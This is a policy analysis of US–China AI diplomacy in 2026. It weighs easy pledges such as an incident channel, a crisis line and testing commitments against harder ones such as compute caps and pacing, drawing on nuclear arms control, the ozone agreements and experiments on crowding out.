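
Some useful acts need no pledge. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could do this because both sides saw the benefit of avoiding an accidental detonation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets.

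The parallel approach does not work for dangers that shrink only if both countries hold back, such as the race that a cap on computing power is meant to slow. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough, in which case he thinks the two governments would have to adapt quickly.

### Five things a pledge might still bring

A pledge can add shared definitions. Neither side gains by hiding what it means by an "AI incident", so agreeing on the term should be easier than agreeing on limits. Undefined terms can obscure violations. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty did not define "naval base" or "fortification", which made it harder to say how far Japan had broken its promise not to fortify its Pacific islands. Clear definitions remove excuses for cheating but don't prevent it. Downs and colleagues also cite a Japanese cruiser that was 20% over its announced size, which vague wording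 can't explain. The two governments could test whether their definitions match by having both delegations classify the same twenty invented incidents and counting the disagreements.

A pledge gives the right officials on each side a regular reason to write to each other. Agreements between Washington and Moscow, for example, oblige their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange messages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. The Carnegie Endowment describes nuclear arms control as a channel of communication that could even substitute for the whole US–Soviet relationship when it was under severe strain. Those talks dealt with real limits on weapons, so a pledge with less substance may not hold officials' attention as well.

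The people in contact also have to know the subject. In July MacCarthy and Schonander passed on a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, and worried that he would make the first meeting more political. Finance and trade officials handled the September round instead. A pledge could fix this by naming the offices on each side that will test models or handle incidents, and requiring them to meet.

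**Knowledge of how well the rival understands a danger.** Sheehan argues that without information, leaders in each country will assume the other has abandoned safety to win the race. Talks can correct this even if neither side trusts the other, because they build confidence in the other side's understanding of a risk, not in its intentions. Suppose a Chinese official says that his country tests whether models can escape human control. An American expert can ask whether the safeguards were off, how many attempts the model had, and what the testers did when it succeeded. Someone who has never run such a test will struggle to answer the last one.

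This evidence is better than a promise alone, since expertise is hard to fake at length. But a delegation may understand a danger that companies at home ignore, and Sheehan says a good conversation does not guarantee action. He also gives no examples of such talks leading one side to revise its view correctly.

A pledge can help protect a policy at home. An official who wants to keep a testing team funded can point out that the president promised another leader that the testing would happen. The evidence that this works is mixed, as the IMF dispute shows, and the AI promises are weaker commitments than a ratified treaty. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that American voters probably wouldn't punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. A later government may also want something different, which is how the Geneva talks lapsed. A pledge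 is more likely to protect a policy if it is tied to a budget line, a regulation or an office with permanent staff.

A pledge can give other countries an example to follow. After the Washington–Moscow hotline proved useful, other states copied it. France set up a line to Moscow in 1966, Britain agreed to one in 1967, and China set one up with Russia in 1998. All three had nuclear weapons and good reasons to want a line anyway, so they may have taken only the design from the first hotline. A common text on AI could still help governments that do not want to choose between Washington and Beijing and now have few forums that include both. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began work in November 2024, did not include China among its first members.

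None of these gains requires the rival to keep its pledge, but definitions, contact and knowledge do require it to attend meetings. An official estimating *b* should count those three only if the rival is likely to attend, whether or not it is likely to cheat.

### From an easy promise to a hard one

Suppose Washington hopes to agree on a cap on computing power with Beijing one day and wants to know whether Beijing is reliable, meaning that it would keep a burdensome promise when nobody could check. Washington initially puts the chance that Beijing is reliable at 50%. Over a year, a reliable government would keep a pledge to answer a crisis line 98% of the time, and an unreliable one would keep it 80% of the time, since answering is so easy.

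Washington's estimate rises only to 55% if Beijing keeps the pledge but falls to 9% if Beijing breaks it. These figures are invented, but whenever nearly everyone would keep a promise, keeping it gives little reassurance about harder ones, while breaking it is a serious warning.

The two sides could make good behaviour informative by adding a small burden that a cheat would mind more than an honest state would. Suppose the pledge also requires each government to publish some of its test results, and that 90% of reliable governments would do so but only 30% of unreliable ones. Publication would then raise Washington's estimate of the chance that Beijing is reliable from 50% to 75%, above the 58% at which the cap became worthwhile in the earlier example.

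To show restraint, a pledge has to burden an aggressive government more than a restrained one. According to *Demonstrating Restraint*, spending money up front is a poor way to do this when the gains from deceit are enormous, because an aggressive state will pay to look harmless. The additions below differ in how well they meet this requirement.

| Addition to a testing pledge | Cost to a government that tests | Difficulty for one that does not |
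|---|---|---|
| Pay into a joint safety fund | The money | The same |
| Publish each year how many models it tested, and for which dangers | Very little | Has to invent figures, which leaks could expose |
| Publish scores for open-weight models | Little | Rival researchers can rerun the tests |
| Let observers watch a test of a model already on sale | Some exposure of methods | Has to build a testing programme to show them |

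The third addition suits China particularly well because so many of its models are open. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites, is a precedent for using observers. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping to advance arms control agreements. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground tests, but it came into force only in 1990, after they agreed on better ways to verify compliance.

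The added burden of a pledge should be small enough that the pledge is still worth keeping if the other side cheats. In the earlier figures, testing left the United States 2 points ahead, so it could accept a yearly count or a visit that takes away 1 point. Publishing its hacking tests in full could take away more than 2 points.

A government that honestly reports its biology tests shows that it takes biological weapons seriously, but not that it would give up a chance to win the AI race. *Demonstrating Restraint* adds that both the rewards for breaking a promise and the people in charge may change before the harder promise falls due, so a signal from 2026 may be weak evidence of how a state will act in 2030.

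### Checking after a year

The simplest way to tell whether a pledge changed anything is to decide beforehand what would happen without it. Downs and colleagues suggest using the situation when the states signed, or the trend in the years before, as a rough baseline. An official can also compare the signatories with countries or companies that the pledge does not cover.

Suppose the US government tested 30% of major American models two years before a pledge and 40% in the year before it. A year after signing, the share is 65%. Over the same year, the share of models tested from comparable developers outside the two countries rose from 40% to 57%.

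| Baseline | Expected share without the pledge | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| The year before signing | 40% | 25 points |
| The earlier trend | 50% | 15 points |
| Developers outside the pledge | 57% | 8 points |

The comparison group gives the lowest figure here because something other than the pledge was pushing everyone to test more. The Hugging Face break-in could easily have that effect. Officials would badly overrate a pledge signed soon afterwards if they credited it with all 25 points.

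Records should start before negotiations become public, because governments and companies may change their behavior once they expect a pledge. For the current talks, that means before the Beijing summit of May 2026. The table lists the records to keep for each pledge.

| Pledge | Record beforehand | Compare a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Which models the government tested, for which dangers, and with safeguards on or off | The share tested, and any release that a result delayed or altered |
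| Incident warnings | For each known incident, the days until the company noticed, told its government, and the other country heard | The same intervals |
| Crisis line | How long an urgent message takes to reach someone who can act | Reply times to unannounced test messages, including at night and on holidays |
| Refusing help with biological weapons | How often each developer's models refuse dangerous and harmless questions | The same measure, with some new questions in case developers trained on the old ones |

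Incidents are rare, so a single year may produce too few warnings to compare. A government can get more data by running twenty drills with its own companies and timing every step.

Before signing, officials should record a forecast of what would happen without the pledge, and they should not revise it later. A year later, they should ask the people who run the tests and staff the hotline to name one decision that would have gone differently without the pledge. If nobody can, and the numbers match the forecast, the pledge has probably had no effect at home. Washington need not drop a pledge that takes almost no effort to keep, but it should stop counting it as progress and should not offer Beijing anything to renew it.

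The same check on China would be much less complete. Washington can time Beijing's replies on the line and count its warnings, but it cannot see tests on closed models. Within the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would be a better judge than the Treasury, whose officials negotiated the arrangement and would like it to have worked.

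## Whether easy pledges crowd out harder ones

A pledge that changes nothing at home can still do harm if signing it makes a harder agreement less likely. This crowding out happens when the easy pledge uses up the attention, political credit or sense of urgency that the harder one needs. Some people who want Washington and Beijing to slow AI development fear that this year's incident channel and White House accord will crowd out a harder agreement. Others think rivals have to make small promises before they can make large ones.

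### How one pledge could help or hurt the next

Suppose the incident channel opens in January, and in March a senator calls for talks on limiting how fast companies may train more capable models. Critics of easy pledges would expect the channel to hurt her chances. The few officials who know both China and AI are busy writing procedures for the channel. The president has already received credit for one agreement, so a second would bring him little extra praise and many complaints from companies. Voters who have heard about a hotline may assume the danger is under control. Diplomats may have come to see "exchange views" as the normal goal, which makes a limit on training look extreme.

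Optimists would expect the channel to help her. By March, officials on both sides know whom to call and may have agreed on definitions that treaty negotiators could reuse. The people who staff the channel also have a budget and a reason to suggest new work for it.

All of this could happen at once, so an official needs to estimate how much the easy pledge changes the chance of the hard one, and how much the hard one is worth. In the invented figures used earlier, a testing pledge was worth 2 points to the United States, and a cap on computing power was worth 14 if both countries kept it. If signing the testing pledge made the cap 10 percentage points less likely, Washington would lose 1.4 points on average from the cap but gain 2 from the pledge, so it should still sign. It should refuse only if the chance of a cap fell by more than about 14 percentage points.

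If the cap had only a 5% chance of being agreed, that chance would be worth 0.7 points. The testing pledge is worth 2 points, so it would be worth signing even if it ended any chance of a cap. But if the harder agreement could prevent a catastrophe, and was therefore worth 200 points, a 5% chance of it would be worth 10. The testing pledge would then do more harm than good if it cut that chance to below 4%. Crowding out is a serious worry when the harder agreement is reasonably likely, or when it is so valuable that even a small chance of it matters.

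### The test ban of 1963

On 20 June 1963, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline. On 5 August, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline was the easier pledge and came first, but it did little to bring about the treaty. President Kennedy had announced the test-ban talks on 10 June, before the hotline agreement, and the line did not start working until 30 August. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting both agreements.

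The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty may have crowded out a ban on all nuclear tests. Kennedy wanted a full ban, but an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, and the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered no more than three. They settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside, and continued testing underground. The Arms Control Association has tallied the tests they ran.

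| | Tests, 1945–1963 | Tests, 1964–1992 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Both | 568 | 1,177 |

The average rose from about 30 tests a year to about 41. This comparison makes the treaty look a little worse than it should, because the two countries ran 175 tests in 1962 alone and only 54 in 1964. But in the ten years from 1964 they ran 563, almost as many as in the previous nineteen years.

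Governments did not finish negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force. The 1963 treaty probably contributed to the delay. Much of the public campaign against testing had grown out of fear of fallout, the radioactive dust that settled on pastures and got into children's milk. When the superpowers moved their tests underground, most of the fallout stopped and the campaign weakened. Kennedy also needed the Senate's consent to the treaty, and to get the American military chiefs' support he had to commit more firmly to continuing vigorous underground testing.

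The case is weaker than it looks, though, because the quarrel over inspections came before the treaty. Without the treaty, Washington and Moscow might have gone on testing in the atmosphere while they argued. In the preamble they also promised, without setting a date, to keep negotiating until they had ended all tests. The treaty probably slowed a full ban somewhat, but it was worth signing because it stopped most of the fallout straight away and a full ban had little chance in 1963.

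### The ozone agreements of 1985 and 1987

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research, data sharing and "appropriate measures" of their own choosing but did not limit any chemical. They had tried and failed to agree on limits. The United States and its allies in the talks wanted to ban most aerosol uses of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, while the European Community preferred a ceiling on production.

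The conference also passed a resolution asking for talks on a protocol to control CFCs, with the aim of adopting it in 1987. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, promising to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to review the limits from 1990 onwards. At the 1990 review they agreed to stop using the chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.

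Other events helped. Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stopped opposing international limits. AI negotiators cannot count on similar events.

Negotiators can still learn from the differences between the two cases. The test ban removed only the part of the danger that people noticed. The Vienna Convention removed none of the danger, so nobody could mistake it for a solution, and the governments had already named a year for the next agreement.

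In this respect an AI incident channel could be more like the test ban. Break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face are the most visible sign that companies are struggling to control their models. If governments warn each other quietly, fewer of these incidents may reach the news, while companies keep training stronger models as fast as before. The two governments could reduce that risk by publishing how many warnings they sent each year, without the details.

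### What happens when people have done their bit

Researchers have tested crowding out more directly in experiments, mostly on climate policy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, many people in Japan joined a national campaign to save electricity. About four years later, Seth Werfel surveyed roughly 12,000 people there about whether they would support a higher carbon tax. Before answering, half of them ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken on a checklist. Kubota (2017) reports in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that this half was about 13% less likely to support the tax than those who had no checklist.

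Werfel then sent the checklist to about 200 people who had answered the survey without it. Those who ticked the most boxes turned most strongly against government action, which suggests they felt they had already done enough. A list with only one very easy action made no significant difference.

Susan Clayton, a psychologist not involved in the work, offered another explanation in Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. She said people want to do their fair share and no more in case others are free riding on their efforts, a worry shared by governments that distrust each other.

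In six experiments published in 2019, Americans considered a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a much easier policy, a "nudge" that would enroll households in renewable electricity unless they opted out. Most participants played the role of a policymaker. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The table shows some of the results.

| Who answered, and which nudge | Support for the tax on its own, or when asked about it first | Support when the nudge was also on offer, or came first |
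|---|---|---|
| 201 people online, green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 802 people online, green energy | 45% | 26% |
| 802 people online, retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| 641 graduates of a public policy school, green energy | 76% | 59% |

The second and third rows come from the same experiment, which described the tax as costly. A nudge about pensions left support for the carbon tax unchanged, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. The nudge reduced support for the tax only when it addressed the same problem. In a repeat of the first experiment with 800 people, support fell by about 8 percentage points, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

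The last experiment tested a remedy. When people heard about the nudge first, 60% supported the tax. When they also learned how little the nudge would reduce emissions, 72% did, about the same as when they heard about the tax first. The information hardly changed support for the nudge.

All of these decisions were hypothetical, and nobody had to pay a tax or face a voter.

### Replications

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, repeated Werfel's checklist test in the United States. In their first study, of 3,182 people, the checklist again reduced support for a carbon tax when the researchers described the tax as a cost to households, but made no difference when they described it as a cost to industry. In the second study, of 1,599 people, the drop was too small to be statistically significant. Pooling the two studies, they found a small negative effect on support.

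In the second study, the effect reversed when some people wrote about how their energy-saving habits reflected their values, identity and view of how people should behave. Support for the tax was 57% in this group, 45% among people who had only ticked boxes, and 50% among those who had done neither exercise.

The effect did appear in a New Zealand survey of 1,846 people who own small rural properties, described in Landcare Research's *Crowding out*. Reading a short text about the importance of individual action reduced their support for climate policy and, to a lesser extent, for protecting wildlife. But the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2025) reported that its researchers had found no such effect in surveys and experiments with more than 1,200 people in Australia and Iran.

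These experiments measure what people think a few minutes after a prompt, but whether the effect lasts matters more for crowding out between governments. Anthropocene's *Do small climate habits help or hurt the bigger cause?* (2026) reports on a study that followed almost 2,800 Australians between 2021 and 2024. People who did more for the climate at home also tended to support climate policy. But the study found little evidence that doing more at home in one year made someone more or less likely to support policy or join a protest the next.

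The evidence that small steps lead to larger ones is also modest. After England introduced a small charge on plastic bags, people who became more supportive of it were more likely to become more supportive of charges on plastic bottles and excess packaging, according to *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior*. The bag charge may have increased support for the other two, or something else, such as news about plastic in the sea, may have increased support for all three.

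Crowding out therefore does happen, but it is usually small, and it depends heavily on how people hear about the easy measure.

### From voters to governments

Ordinary people and governments can both feel that they have done enough, but they decide differently. An official preparing for a summit has a staff and months of briefings, so she can work on an easy agreement and a hard one at the same time. She probably also knows that a hotline will not slow anyone's research. But governments have limited time for any one subject, and their leaders care more about getting credit than most people do.

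Some evidence comes from people close to government. More than half of the policy-school graduates in the 2019 experiments had held jobs that influenced public policy, and the nudge reduced their support for the tax too. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. Learning about even fairly modest voluntary programmes, in which companies limited their own pollution, made all three groups less keen on strict government rules.

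The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. In an earlier version of the paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported it only when nearly all companies joined. When a prominent company stays out of a voluntary programme, people apparently remember why they wanted a law.

These findings are more directly relevant to the White House accord, in which companies promise to police themselves, than to the incident channel. Nobody has run an experiment on whether one agreement between rival states makes negotiators less willing to seek another. The test ban and the ozone talks are better evidence on that question, though two cases cannot settle it.

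### What the critics wanted in September

By September 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter with a harder proposal. They urged the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means developing the most advanced models slowly enough that people can still understand and control them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

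The liberal think tank Center for American Progress (2026), in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, asked the two governments to take up the idea that month. It put an easy pledge, an emergency line, at the top of its list of five goals. But it wanted the line to come with harder steps, and called proposals for companies to police themselves "insufficient to the moment". The table compares its list with what the two governments published after Xi's visit to Washington.

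| What the think tank asked for | What the governments announced |
|---|---|
| A line for urgent AI safety concerns | A channel for AI incidents, without rules for using it |
| A definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down | Nothing |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | Another round of the general AI dialogue in November |
| A declaration that both will publish research on controlling AI | Nothing |
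| A joint statement by the presidents about loss of control | Two separate lists, neither of which mentions it |

Only the easiest item survived mostly intact. To a critic this looks like crowding out, since both presidents got an AI agreement without having to say anything about speed.

The order of events suggests that easier pledges did not crowd out a pause. Bessent ruled one out on 8 September, before the governments had announced the channel or Trump had signed the accord. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. Distrust of China is enough to explain that answer.

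An easy proposal can also crowd out a harder one before anyone signs anything, by taking its place on the agenda. The Center for American Progress cites a Reuters report that Washington went into the September talks with the idea of asking both countries' laboratories to police themselves and share information about cyberattacks. Chinese state television had suggested that the talks begin by separating genuine security threats from commercial competition. The think tank also mentions a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of abilities that could do serious harm. Beijing may not have been serious about any of this, but leading with self-policing made Washington less likely to find out whether it was.

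### Whether a harder deal was on offer

Defenders of the September pledges can reply that the pledges displaced nothing, because nobody had a harder agreement ready. Sheehan wrote in July that binding, enforceable agreements were "probably not possible right now". He thought starting with modest goals could lay a more solid foundation and avoid the pitfalls of aiming unrealistically high. His colleague Scott Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in May, doubted there would ever be a good time for AI diplomacy between the two countries, but thought 2026 was a much better time than 2024.

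The reply is convincing about pacing. The employees' letter did not say how pacing would work, neither government had proposed a text, and any agreement to slow down would have faced the same problem of trust as the cap on computing power. If the chance of a pacing deal in September was a few per cent, the expected loss from removing that chance entirely would be only a few per cent of the deal's value. That could still be a large loss if slowing down is the only way to avoid a catastrophe, as some of the letter's supporters believe. But there is no sign so far that the channel reduced the chance of a deal.

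The accord is more worrying, because the harder measure it competes with is an American law, which Congress could pass without Beijing's agreement. The Center for American Progress notes that Illinois has already passed a law requiring independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028. The accord only recommends outside auditors, but a legislator in another state could easily conclude that the companies are already dealing with the problem. The six signatories also include most of the leading American developers, which is close to the condition under which Malhotra and his colleagues found the strongest effect.

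A weak American law would in turn make a deal with China harder, because the Chinese broadcaster's other condition was that the United States apply any rules to its own companies first. American negotiators could cite a law with penalties as proof that it had done so, but the accord would hardly satisfy a suspicious counterpart.

### Leaving room for the harder pledge

Washington should not hold back an easy pledge until Beijing accepts a hard one. If a crisis line is worth having on its own, refusing to open it until Beijing agrees to a pacing deal would leave the United States without its protection in the meantime. Negotiators can protect the harder agreement with less sacrifice through the wording and timing of the easy one.

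A clause in the incident channel's founding text might read as follows.

> This channel is a minimum. It helps the two sides respond to AI incidents but does not make AI systems safer. The two sides will meet by 30 June 2027 to discuss which abilities in an AI model would justify slowing its development. They will publish what they agree and disagree on. Each year they will review whether to end this arrangement, keep it or add to it.

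The first two sentences work like the information that restored support for the carbon tax. Legislators and reporters learn from them how little the channel does, and admitting this doesn't make the channel less useful. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, similarly advises campaigners to present small acts as steps towards a larger goal. Officials will be tempted to omit the second sentence because leaders prefer to announce solutions.

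The third sentence includes both a topic and a date. The signatories of the 1963 treaty named only a topic, an end to all tests, and took 33 years to agree on it, while the governments in Vienna also set a year and met it. A date alone will not produce an agreement, but if it is missed, somebody has to explain why. The topic should also be narrow enough for a single meeting. The Center for American Progress suggests starting with a narrow definition of a threat and widening it over time.

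Publishing the disagreements makes it harder to quietly drop the subject. Beijing may resist, but each side could then publish its own account, as both did in September.

The R Street Institute would object to this clause because it fears that talks turn into limits. But the clause only obliges the two governments to meet, and the yearly review gives either one a regular chance to leave. At that review, the governments must consider both ending the pledge and extending it, which can serve both people who fear that talks will drift into limits and people who fear that they will stagnate.

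The order in which negotiators raise proposals may also matter. In the 2019 experiments, people supported the tax more when they considered it before the nudge, and they supported the nudge just as much. The Center for American Progress recommends a similar order for the talks, starting with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and then asking whether China is open to ways of pacing development. If China refuses, the United States has lost little time and can still sign the easy pledge the same day. If the easy pledge comes first, the delegations may run out of time for the harder one, or may be unwilling to risk a success they have already announced.

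Washington could also have different officials run the channel and prepare the talks on pacing. Officials who do both will usually put the channel first, because only the channel produces urgent messages.

### Signs to look for

Even so, easy pledges may begin to crowd out harder ones without anyone intending it. The table lists signs of this, where an official could find them, and what else might explain them.

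| Sign | Where to look | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A harder topic disappears from the talks | Agendas of successive rounds | A quarrel over chips or Taiwan |
| Officials answer questions about limits by pointing to the channel or the accord | Press briefings and hearings | They opposed limits already |
| Legislators drop or weaken an AI bill | Congress and state legislatures | Lobbying, or a crowded calendar |
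| The date for the next step passes without a meeting | The two governments' announcements | Relations have worsened generally |
| Public concern falls while incidents do not | Polls, compared with the number of known incidents | Other news |

Most of these signs are ambiguous on their own, and the stated reason is the best clue to what they mean. A legislator who drops an audit bill and says the accord made it unnecessary is describing crowding out, which is not the case if the bill was dropped for lack of votes. Officials should also count evidence that easy pledges help produce harder ones, such as a harder proposal from people who met through the channel or an agreed definition that appears in a later draft.

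The record so far is mixed. Two months after the September pledges, Trump spoke in favour of moderate safety rules and Bessent announced an understanding on military decisions, so the subject is still being discussed. Neither man mentioned the pace of development. On 8 September, Bessent had said that the United States could not pause because China would not. If he or his successor later says that nobody needs to slow down because the two countries have a channel, the channel will have replaced distrust of China as the excuse, and the critics will have been at least partly right.
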